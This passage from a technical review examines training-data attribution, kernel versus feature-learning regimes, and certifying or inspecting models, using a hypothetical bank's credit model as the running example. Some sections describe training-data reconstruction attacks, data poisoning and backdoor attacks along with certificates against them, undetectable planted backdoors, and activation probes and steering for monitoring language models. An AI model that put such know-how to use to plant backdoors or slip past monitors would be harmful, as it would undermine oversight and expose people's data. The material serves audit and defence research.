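Researchers test these methods with the linear datamodelling score, or LDS. They delete a random subset of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model and measure its loss on a test example. The attribution method predicts this loss by adding up its scores for the deleted records. The researchers repeat this for many subsets and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets. An LDS of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 is no better than guessing. The score does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. Random subsets also rarely contain every copy of a near-duplicated record, so a method could have a high LDS and still miss a pair like records 1 and 2.

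*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the training run itself instead of linearising the trained network. It gives each record a weight of 1 if the record is included and 0 if it is not. The test loss after training is then a function of these weights, and MAGIC calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight.

The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with the effect of the final parameters on the test loss. At each step, it calculates how the records in that batch affected the next set of parameters and adds the result to those records' scores. It then calculates how the test loss depends on the parameters before that step. The method needs the model's state at every step, but it stores only a few states and recomputes the others.

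For a single training run with fixed initial parameters and data order, MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each training record's weight. Deleting a record changes its weight from 1 to 0, and the derivative predicts the effect well only if the loss changes almost linearly over that range. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's predictions were nearly perfect when they deleted 1% of the data and less accurate when they deleted 20%.

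On CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap may arise because the test used one fixed training run, whereas TRAK, one of the earlier methods, averages over several. An ordinary image classifier is unlikely to stay in the kernel regime, so feature learning doesn't seem to rule out accurate attribution.

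MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it needs this for each test example, so explaining 1,000 rejections would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. It also requires the slope itself to change smoothly with the data weights, which many standard training recipes do not ensure. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps before attribution begins, but the scores then leave out the earliest data.

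### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models that learned a skill from scratch. They trained models of 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures written out in words, and traces of computer code. The training problems included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems of the missing type, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

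The 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 by a third of the way through training, and the smaller one solved 189 by the end. Models trained without arithmetic solved none. But the skill was narrow. Models trained on arithmetic solved up to 99% of problems in some familiar notations, but at most 2% of the same problems in English.

For the smaller model, attribution over the whole run of 30,518 steps failed at first because numbers grew too large for the computer to represent, leaving almost 45% of the scores non-finite. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then capped the size of the derivative as it passed back through training. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 retrained models for each, neither could be distinguished from chance.

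Attribution worked much better over shorter training windows. For the larger model, the researchers took four checkpoints, trained each for another 100 steps on new data, and attributed only those steps. They checked the scores by deleting 48 random subsets per window, each with 1% of the data.

| Stage at the start of the window | Test problems solved, out of 200 | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.99 |
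| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.99 |

A simpler method, which multiplies the gradients on a training example and a test example at a single checkpoint, had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21. Its results still looked sensible because it rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, so an auditor who judged the method by how plausible its explanations were would have been misled.

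The scores for individual 512-token blocks of text applied only to the run that produced them. When the researchers changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks correlated with the old one at 0.09 or less. But the families that contained the most influential blocks stayed the same. The next table shows each family's share of the 5% of blocks that were most helpful and the 5% that were most harmful while the skill was appearing, relative to its share of the data. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight passes.

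| Deleted data | Relative share of helpful blocks | Relative share of harmful blocks | Problems solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

The scores of helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled within each family, so the average score of a worked example was close to zero. But the model never learned the skill without any worked examples. Adding up scores for single blocks can therefore be as misleading for a large group as it was for records 1 and 2. Worked examples were the only family in the same format as the test, so they may matter partly because they teach that format. The result for web text is hard to interpret because deleting web text raised the proportion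 of arithmetic in the remaining data.

Attribution over a short window also misses the effect of earlier training. In another experiment, the researchers trained one small model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained on code solved 130 test problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic phase scored above 0.99 for both models, but it could not trace any of this difference to the code.

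### Why long runs are harder

In the full run, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training. At 0.45% per step, it would grow by a factor of 1.6 over 100 steps and by a factor of more than 10⁵⁹ over 30,518 steps. Standard single precision can hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸.

Feature learning could cause such growth. With plain gradient descent, each step back through training multiplies the derivative by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η the learning rate and H the Hessian of the batch loss. For a linearised model with squared loss, H has no negative eigenvalues, so the derivative cannot grow if the steps are small enough. The derivative can grow in a network that learns features, because H can have negative eigenvalues there. For example, when the two-weight network a·w·x starts near zero, H has an eigenvalue of about −1. With a learning rate of 0.01,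 a small difference in the starting weights can then grow by about 1% per step until the output approaches its target.

*MathaMAGICal* does not establish that this is what happened, because its experiments did not vary the training regime. The optimiser, AdamW, could also have amplified small differences. Capping the derivative made the scores finite but also changed them, which may explain why they were still inaccurate. For the smaller model, LDS fell from at least 0.57 over 100-step windows to −0.08 over 400-step windows, but it also fell with small batches, and the experiments did not fully separate the effects of window length and batch size. Repeating the whole-run test on a linearised model trained on the same data would help show how much feature learning matters.

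*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identified another source of error in a related group of methods, which assume SGD training even when the model was trained with AdamW. Correcting this assumption raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at a low learning rate. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. For a small image classifier, the corrected method's correlation fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.09 at 0.001.

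This pattern fits the idea that attribution gets harder as training moves a network further from a linear approximation. But Deng and colleagues did not measure how much the kernel changed, and a model trained at a very low learning rate may also have learned much less.

### Influence that changes sign

A training example can help a model early in training and harm it later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Training on a dog helped the network with a sparrow during the first stage, when both counted as animals, but made it worse at sparrows during the second. The researchers confirmed this by retraining without the dog. They also deleted examples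 for short periods, and the loss changed most when they did this at the time of peak influence.

Pythia language models showed similar changes. Very early in training, examples of opening brackets and similar marks helped the models learn the closing ones, and vice versa, but this soon reversed as the models learned to tell them apart. The influence of repeated patterns on one another grew for about 30,000 steps and then declined.

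A whole-run score can hide changes in a record's influence between stages. If a record lowers the loss by 3 units in one stage and raises it by 3 in the next, its total is zero, even though it mattered in both. The total may still correctly predict the effect of removing the record, but an auditor could not use it to learn how the model acquired a behaviour.

A training example's influence can change sign during training even without feature learning. Suppose a fixed kernel gives two training examples, a dog and a sparrow, a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 1 to themselves, and the model has to learn two features that they share and one on which they differ. Under gradient descent with small steps, the model learns the shared features nine times as fast as the difference. After 0.1 units of time, the squared error on the sparrow is 2.36 with the dog in the training set and 2.46 without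 it, so including the dog helps. After 1 unit, the error is 0.72 with the dog and 0.41 without it, so including the dog hurts. The advantage of the kernel regime is that an auditor can calculate how this influence changes throughout training from the fixed kernel.

### Effects on a distribution of runs

A regulator might care more about what the bank's training procedure tends to produce than about one training run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines a record's influence as its effect on the whole distribution of models that different seeds would give. Two records can differ greatly by this measure even if deleting either has a similar effect on the average. In a small regression problem, deleting one training point barely moved the average prediction at a test input but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

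For the bank, deleting such a record could leave an applicant's average score unchanged while making a rejection more likely in some runs. In the infinite-width kernel regime, both effects can be calculated exactly from the formulas for the mean and variance of the output. For other networks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate them by differentiating through several training runs or by using influence functions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate from differentiating through training approaches the influence-function estimate as training continues, apart from changes along directions where the loss is flat. This helps explain why influence functions can work even when the loss has no unique minimum.

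They also argue that earlier studies were too quick to conclude that attribution methods cannot predict the effect of deleting one record. The effect may be small compared with the variation between seeds. If deletion shifts an average score by 0.01 and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shift reaches two standard errors only after about 800 runs with the record and 800 without it.

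### Adding up the training path

The output of a network that learns features can also be written as an exact weighted sum over the training data, if someone records the whole path of training. At each step, the change in the output equals the change in the parameters multiplied by the output's average gradient along the line between the old and new parameters. The parameter change is a sum of contributions from the training examples and from weight decay. Adding the output changes from every step to the initial output gives the final output.

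*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) extended this decomposition to AdamW and further divided each contribution among the model's parameters. When the gradient was sampled at 100 points along each step, the decomposition reproduced every classification by three small models. With ten points, it agreed with a small transformer only 75% of the time.

A full breakdown has one entry for every combination of training step, parameter, training example and output. For 1,000 steps, a million parameters, 10,000 examples and one output, that is 10 trillion numbers, or 80 terabytes at eight bytes each. An auditor can save space by summing entries early, for example over all the parameters in a layer, but still needs the model's checkpoints, the optimiser's settings and state, and the order of the data.

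Eichin and colleagues studied 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They drew a new batch of text with the same mixture of languages as the original data and simulated one update at each checkpoint. Their decomposition of the resulting loss changes reproduced them to within about 0.01% on average and showed which layers contributed most at different stages. Because the updates were simulated, the decomposition could not trace an output to particular documents in the original training data.

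Even a complete decomposition does not predict the effect of deleting an example. In the bank's three-record model, record 1 contributes 0.5 to the score, but deleting it changes the score by 0.1. In a network that learns features, deleting an example would also change the path of the parameters, and therefore the contributions of all the other examples. In Eichin and colleagues' tests on two image datasets, their data scores predicted the effects of deletion slightly less well than TRAK's, and no method predicted them well.

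### Recovering the training set from the weights

In the kernel regime, an auditor may be able to recover the training data itself. The total change in a linearised model's parameters is

θ − θ₀ = c₁∇f(x₁; θ₀) + … + cₙ∇f(xₙ; θ₀)

where the coefficients are the same as in the weighted sum for the output. Someone who has the starting and final weights can search for inputs and coefficients that reproduce this change. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, prove that at infinite width, a perfect match recovers the entire training set, provided that all inputs have the same length as vectors.

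The reconstruction attack was tested on networks with two hidden layers, trained on up to 500 small images. Reconstructions from the widest networks, with 4,096 neurons per layer, looked almost identical to the originals. Fewer images could be recovered from narrower networks. Reconstruction was worse when the neural tangent kernel had changed more during training, and better when a linearised model was trained instead.

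An auditor can use this to check a developer's records. If the bank claims to have trained a linearised model on a certain dataset, the auditor can calculate the parameter change that the dataset should have produced and compare it with the actual change.

The same property threatens the privacy of people in the data, especially unusual people. Loo and colleagues found that the examples with large coefficients were the easiest to reconstruct, and these tend to be outliers that the model is slow to fit. In the bank's model, the outlier is the borrower who defaulted, whose coefficient is −1. When Loo and colleagues removed the most exposed examples and retrained, other examples became easy to reconstruct, so removal does not solve the problem.

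The attack requires the starting weights, which a bank could keep secret if it trained from scratch. But many developers start from a public pretrained model. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned such models on one to five images per class and recovered some of those images, though at limited quality.

Feature learning makes this attack harder, but it does not guarantee privacy. An earlier attack by Haim and co-authors recovered part of a training set from the final weights alone, although Loo and colleagues had difficulty reproducing it. Language models can also repeat passages of their training text word for word, so an attacker can recover those passages without access to the weights.

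## Is a kernel-regime model easier to certify or inspect?

A kernel-regime model is easier to certify against tampering with its training data, because a fixed kernel determines the effect of training. But it can still be fragile to small changes in its inputs, and its hidden layers contain no learned concepts to inspect.

### Proofs against poisoned training data

Suppose an attacker can slightly alter some of the bank's training records to change the decision on one applicant, which is called data poisoning. The bank cannot rule out such an attack by testing, because there are infinitely many possible alterations and each would need a new training run.

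Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, avoid the retraining with a method called QPCert. They first replace the network with a support vector machine (SVM), a kernel method for classification. If an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime trains on a suitable loss, it learns the same function as an SVM that uses the network's NTK. The SVM's score for an applicant x is

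f(x) = y₁α₁K(x, x₁) + … + yₙαₙK(x, xₙ)

where yᵢ is the label of record i (1 or −1) and αᵢ is the weight that training gives to that record, between zero and a fixed cap. The sign of the score is the decision.

An attacker who alters the records changes the similarities K, and through them the weights α. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so its solutions are exactly the values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. QPCert can therefore search for the lowest score among all values that satisfy these conditions, without running any training. Some of the conditions are either/or choices, which QPCert represents with variables that must equal 0 or 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. If the lowest score is positive, no permitted alteration can turn the acceptance into a rejection.

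One difficulty is that the score is nonlinear, because it multiplies unknown similarities by unknown weights. QPCert computes the lowest and highest value each similarity could take and lets each product vary between the corresponding limits, independently of the others. This keeps the proof valid but makes its bounds looser than necessary.

For example, suppose there are two records, one from an applicant who repaid and one from an applicant who defaulted. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other. A new applicant has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. If the cap is too high to affect the weights, both weights are 1 and the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The attacker can shift each similarity between two different people by a limited amount.

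| Largest shift | True lowest score | QPCert's lower bound | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.02 | No |

In the second case the acceptance is safe, but QPCert cannot prove it.

Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on graph neural networks, which combine each item's features with those of the items linked to it. Their datasets included Cora-MLb, which has 1,235 scientific papers, and WikiCSb, which has 4,660 Wikipedia articles. Each had only 20 labelled examples. QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter all 20. Its bounds were close to what an actual attack could achieve when the alterations were small, but the gap widened for larger ones. QPCert also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters the test example as well.

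Certifying one prediction on Cora-MLb usually took between a few seconds and a minute. On the full dataset, with seven classes and 20 labelled papers in each, it took between a minute and ten hours. The program uses two binary variables for each labelled example, so a bank with a million labelled records would need two million variables, in addition to the computation required for the kernel matrix.

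### Exact certificates for flipped labels

An attacker might change the labels instead, for example by marking a defaulted loan as repaid. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives a certificate against this attack that is no more cautious than necessary. The NTK depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so the similarities stay fixed. Each remaining product involves a label of 1 or −1, so linear inequalities can represent it exactly.

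The certificate has two versions. One allows a different attack on each test prediction. The other, called collective, assumes a single attack chosen to change as many predictions as possible. The collective version is more realistic, since the bank trains one model and uses it for everyone. The table shows the share of 50 randomly chosen test predictions on Cora-MLb that survive the worst collective attack, averaged over five seeds.

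| Labels flipped, out of 20 | Graph network | Graph network without ReLU | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 49.6% | 40.0% |

These are true worst cases, so flipping one label out of 20 can change about a third of the fully connected model's predictions, which shows that a model can be easy to certify and still be fragile. With four flipped labels, the separate certificates could not guarantee any prediction, although any one attack still left more than 40% of the graph networks' predictions unchanged.

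Sabanayagam and colleagues call it infeasible to check every possible attack beyond one or two flips, but with 20 labels there are only 1,350 ways to flip up to three, and retraining a tiny SVM that many times would not take long. The program becomes more useful as the number of possible attacks grows, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of labels.

### From the kernel to an actual network

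Both groups computed their results with SVMs and never trained the corresponding networks. The proof holds exactly for the SVM and for a network of infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has h neurons, the output differs from the SVM's by at most about ln h/√h, with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. Without the constants, this limit is 0.22 at a width of 1,000 and 0.09 at a width of 10,000. The bound of 0.12 in the two-record example would therefore carry over to the wider network but not to the narrower one. Even then, the bank would know only that most random starting weights lead to a safe network, and its own network could be an exception.

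The argument fails at an earlier step for a network that learns features, because its kernel changes during training in a way that depends on the labels. An attacker who flips a label therefore also changes the kernel's similarities between inputs.

However, some certificates work for any model. Gosch and colleagues list several, including a method by Levine and Feizi that trains many models on separate pieces of the data and takes a majority vote. Suppose 100 models vote on an applicant, with 70 for acceptance and 30 for rejection. If each altered record can affect only one model, an attacker who alters 19 records can reduce the majority to 51 against 49 but cannot reverse it. The models can learn features freely, but each is trained on only 1% of the data, whereas the kernel approach certifies a single model trained on all of it.

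### Small changes to the input

A linearised model is linear in its parameters, but its output can still change sharply with the input. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that this happens in two-layer ReLU networks that stay in the kernel regime.

A linear function of 10,000 inputs shows how small input changes can reverse a model's decision. Suppose the inputs and the random weights all have a typical size of 1, and the function divides the weighted sum by √10,000 = 100. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output is about 1. Shifting each input by 2% of its weight changes the output by about 0.02 × 10,000/100 = 2, because all the shifts push it the same way. That is enough to reverse a typical decision. In the kernel regime, the weights stay close to their random starting values, so training does not remove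 this sensitivity.

The theorem concerns inputs of d numbers, scaled to length 1. The output weights are fixed at 1 or −1, the hidden weights start Gaussian, and each neuron's weights move by at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the width. Under these conditions, for any given input, with high probability, a change of length about 1/√d reverses the network's decision. An attacker can find this change with one step along the gradient of the output with respect to the input. So for at least 90% of inputs, a change of about this size (ignoring logarithmic factors) produces a wrong answer, even if the network classifies unaltered inputs well.

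The result holds for every network that close to its starting weights, however it was trained. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, therefore cannot help unless it moves the weights further from where they started.

The theorem also requires the width to lie between about d^2.4 and e^(d^0.24), ignoring constants. If the constants equal 1, no width meets both bounds until d reaches about three million. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784 and the bounds are 8.8 million and 141. The proof therefore mainly concerns the limit of very large d, and the evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues confirmed that changes of length about 1/√d were enough to fool trained two-layer networks. Because the theorem sets an upper bound on width, it does not cover the infinitely wide networks that QPCert certifies.

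Leaving the kernel regime seems to make networks more robust. In the same experiments, accuracy under attack rose when the weights could move further from their starting values. But feature learning is not enough to make a network robust. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi and co-authors that gradient descent with very small steps favours networks that can be fooled by small changes to their inputs.

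Feature learning can also make a network depend on a shortcut. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 553 photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network first fitted the training data with almost no feature learning and classified about 80% of new images correctly. Its first layer then came to respond mainly to the star, and accuracy rose to 99.4%. Recolouring the star would then have had a good chance of changing the network's answer.

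An audit can miss deliberate tampering even when a model is linear in its features. Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in a model that is linear in random features so that no efficient check will detect it.

### Looking for concepts in the hidden layers

In the kernel regime, an inspector who searches the activations for a direction that represents an applicant's postcode has no learned direction to find.

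Radhakrishnan and colleagues illustrated the difference with two networks that learned to detect glasses in photographs of faces. They froze the first layer of one at its random starting weights and trained every layer of the other. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on new faces. A plot of how strongly the first layer weighted each pixel showed the outline of a pair of glasses in the fully trained network and no pattern in the network with the frozen layer.

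*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) reports something similar in Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It treats two images as similar if the same small changes to the weights raised or lowered the loss on both. Before training, these similarities had no coherent structure. During training, animals separated from objects, then dogs formed their own group, and finer categories followed.

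A wide layer of random neurons preserves much of the information in its input, so a probe may learn to detect postcodes from it even though training never taught the network anything about them. The probe's success would then show that postcodes can be computed from the activations, but not that the network uses them.

### Features from the empirical NTK

The kernel can still help us inspect a network that has left the kernel regime. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, computed the empirical NTK of trained networks and examined the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every example in a dataset, so we can compare it with a property such as "the next word is a noun".

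The first test used a network that had learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Earlier work had established that such networks use waves, such as cos(2πka/29) for different values of k. There are 28 of these waves for each of a, b, a + b and a − b. The kernel had two clear groups of 56 strong eigenvectors. On a scale where 28 means a perfect match, the first group scored 27.5 for the waves in a and the second scored 26.5 for the waves in a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

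The first group was present before training because the architecture makes the kernel depend on whether two sums share a number. A fixed kernel can therefore have readable structure, but that structure comes from the architecture and the inputs. The second group came to match the waves in a + b during training, and the match improved fastest around the time the network began to generalise.

A small transformer trained on the same task used only a few values of k, which differed between seeds. The run that Lin analysed used two, and the strongest eigenvectors in several layers matched the corresponding waves almost perfectly. An infinite-width kernel is the same for every seed, so inspecting it could not have shown which values a particular run would use.

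Lin also tried the method on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin calculated 25 eigenvectors and compared how well they and the principal components of the model's activations detected 14 grammatical properties of the next word. The score is the chance that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

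| Property of the next word | Best eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors did better on 13 of the 14 properties. But Lin used labelled passages to choose the best of up to 450 eigenvectors for each property, so an auditor would need to know what to look for. The results are also only correlations, since Lin did not test whether changing the model along one of the eigenvectors would change its behaviour.

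### A kernel method that learns features

Feature learning does not require a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' recursive feature machine (RFM) adds it to an ordinary kernel method. The RFM first fits a kernel model and then measures how sensitive the fitted output is to each input, using the matrix

M = average over the training examples of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

Here the gradient is with respect to the input, not the parameters. The RFM then uses M to measure the distance between examples, so that differences in influential inputs count for more. It refits the kernel model with this distance and repeats the process.

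For example, suppose the bank's first fit is f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.1x₂. The gradient is (2, 0.1) for every applicant, so a difference of 1 now counts as a distance of 2 in the first answer and 0.1 in the second. In the next round, the kernel will treat two applicants with the same first answer as nearly identical.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that fully connected networks learn features in much the same way. They expect WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, to be proportional to M calculated for that layer's inputs. They proved this in special cases and tested it on 121 tabular datasets, using five-layer networks whose first-layer weights started near zero. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. Simon and colleagues count the proposal among the field's simple empirical laws.

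The matrix M can expose a model's shortcuts. A network trained to recognise lipstick in photographs was 90.8% accurate, but M showed that it relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points. This test is stronger evidence than a correlation because it confirms that the network's decision depends on the eyes.

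On the 121 datasets, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning, 82.7% for the NTK and 79.4% for neural networks. For data like the bank's, an RFM could therefore be more accurate than a neural network and easier to inspect.

However, it would lose some advantages of a fixed kernel. Once M is known, the final fit has a closed formula, but M depends on the training records and their labels. Deleting a record or flipping a label would change the kernel, so neither the exact calculation used for data attribution nor the label-flipping certificate would apply. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) analyses how M changes between rounds, but only for a linear version of the method.

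### Monitoring language models

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used RFMs as probes for language models. They collected a model's activations on labelled prompts, such as true and hallucinated answers, and trained an RFM on each layer to predict the labels. The leading eigenvectors of M gave the directions that mattered most for the prediction, and a final predictor combined results from all layers. The method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts.

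The table compares hallucination detectors on three benchmarks. All the probes use activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The answer on the third benchmark is one of six types of question likely to cause hallucinations.

| Detector | HaluEval | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM probes, combined by an RFM | 93.8% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| Linear regression probes, combined by linear regression | 92.9% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
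| Logistic regression probes, combined by logistic regression | 93.5% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| Asking Llama-3.1-8B directly | 60.0% | 54.3% | 39.9% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

On HaluEval and HaluEval-Wild, most of the improvement comes from reading activations instead of asking a model. The choice of probe matters less. The RFM beats linear regression by 0.9 points on HaluEval and by 2.3 points on FAVA, where results varied by about 4 points between random splits of the data.

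Beaglehole and colleagues also added the directions they found to Llama's activations as it ran, which made it translate Python programs into JavaScript, or answer questions about one person called Newton as if they were about another. These interventions show that the directions can affect the model's behavior, which Lin's experiments did not test. But they do not prove that the model normally uses these directions for the same purpose.

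Like the other probes, an RFM needs examples of the concept in advance, so an auditor cannot use it to search for a concept they have not thought of. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that using the method was like fishing "with bait for the right species of fish" instead of a large net. The auditor also needs access to the activations, and UC San Diego reports that the researchers could not test the method on closed commercial models such as Claude.

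## How far is frontier training from either regime?

Large networks almost certainly leave the kernel regime during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They come closer to the idealised feature-learning limit, but differ from it in width, depth and optimiser. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on a narrow task, can stay much closer to the linear behaviour of the kernel regime, although the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks.

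### How to measure the distance

Researchers can measure how far a training run has departed from the kernel regime in three main ways. They can compare the empirical NTK before and after the run, do the same for the hidden activations, or train the linearised model on the same data and compare its outputs with the network's.

These measures can give different results. If training doubles every entry of the NTK, the kernel has changed by 100%. But in the closed-form solution for squared loss, K(x, X) doubles while K(X, X)⁻¹ halves, so the trained function is the same as with a fixed kernel, and training runs twice as fast. Researchers therefore often separate the kernel's direction from its scale. They treat two kernel matrices as vectors and calculate the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the matrices differ only in scale.

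The distance the weights have moved is a poor substitute, because under µP most weights barely move even though the activations change substantially.

All of these measurements require access to a model's weights. The developers of the strongest closed models publish none of them, so the evidence comes from published recipes and from open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Why pretraining leaves the kernel regime

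Large training steps can change the kernel even in a network that would stay in the kernel regime with small steps. One example is the two-weight network a·w·x, starting from a = 10 and w = 0 and trained to output 1 at x = 1. Its NTK starts at 100, so its linearised model is stable only at learning rates below 2/100 = 0.02. The table shows training at a learning rate of 0.03, with the error defined as the output minus the target.

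| Step | Error of the linearised model | Error of the network | NTK of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 2 | −4 | −4.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 100 |
| 4 | −16 | −15.3 | 97 |
| 5 | 32 | 26.1 | 91 |
| 6 | −64 | −28.6 | 62 |
| 7 | 128 | 4.3 | 13 |
| Much later | Still growing | 0 | 7.5 |

Each step multiplies the linearised model's error by −2, so the error grows without bound. The network's error grows the same way at first, but the large swings also shrink a, which lowers the kernel. Once the kernel is below 2/0.03, or about 67, the steps are small enough that the network can converge. Researchers call this growth and recovery a catapult.

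Later in training, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian) tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then fluctuate around that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability. With squared loss, the sharpness is nearly proportional to the NTK's largest eigenvalue, so a network whose sharpness has risen to 2/η has already changed its kernel.

In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) found that the kernel also becomes more aligned with the task at the edge of stability. They trained a four-layer network to classify about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images into two classes, using several learning rates and stopping each run at about the same training loss. Higher learning rates produced kernels whose top eigenvectors matched the labels better.

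Alignment improved mainly while the sharpness was falling. In one run, the alignment score rose by 0.029 over six steps of falling sharpness, then fell by 0.021 over the next 15 steps as the sharpness rose again. A small vision transformer showed the same pattern. These were small networks, trained mostly with squared loss and on all the data at every step, so the results suggest a mechanism for large models but don't show how far those models' kernels move.

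Cross-entropy loss is another reason to expect the weights to move far from initialization. When the target probability for the correct class is 1, no finite difference between the logits minimizes the loss, so the logits keep growing and the weights eventually leave the region where the linear approximation holds. With two classes and a target of 0.95, by contrast, the loss is lowest when the logits differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

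Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that a wide network stays in the kernel regime under this loss if every class has a positive target probability, as in label smoothing, or if training penalises the distance of the weights from their starting values. The gap between the network and its linearised model then shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

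Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values, so it does not have this effect. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the decay in AdamW shrinks the weights by 0.003% per step. After 100,000 steps at that rate, about 5% of each weight's starting value remains, and the rest of the weight comes from updates. An expansion around the random starting point is then unlikely to be very useful.

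### The puzzle of the standard parameterization

In Yang and Hu's theory, the standard parameterization is in the kernel regime at its largest stable learning rate, which is proportional to 1/n for a network of width n. Yet networks trained with this parameterization learn features, and their best learning rate usually falls more slowly with width, at about 1/√n. When width increases from 256 to 4,096, the theory implies dividing the learning rate by 16, but in experiments dividing it by about 4 often works better.

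Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, first checked whether the finite width of real networks could explain the gap. The catapult did not explain it in a two-layer linear network under the standard parameterization, where the learning rate still had to fall as 1/n. The team also found a larger gap in two-layer networks that had seen the data only once, so neither training length nor depth was the main cause.

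Another possibility was that weight updates stop lining up with a layer's inputs, which would make large steps safer in wide networks. In transformers trained with AdamW, this alignment weakened during training but depended little on width, even after about 2,000 batches. Kosson and colleagues found that µP's assumptions about alignment soon failed, but they used a different measure and mostly longer runs with large batches. So the question remains open for full-length pretraining.

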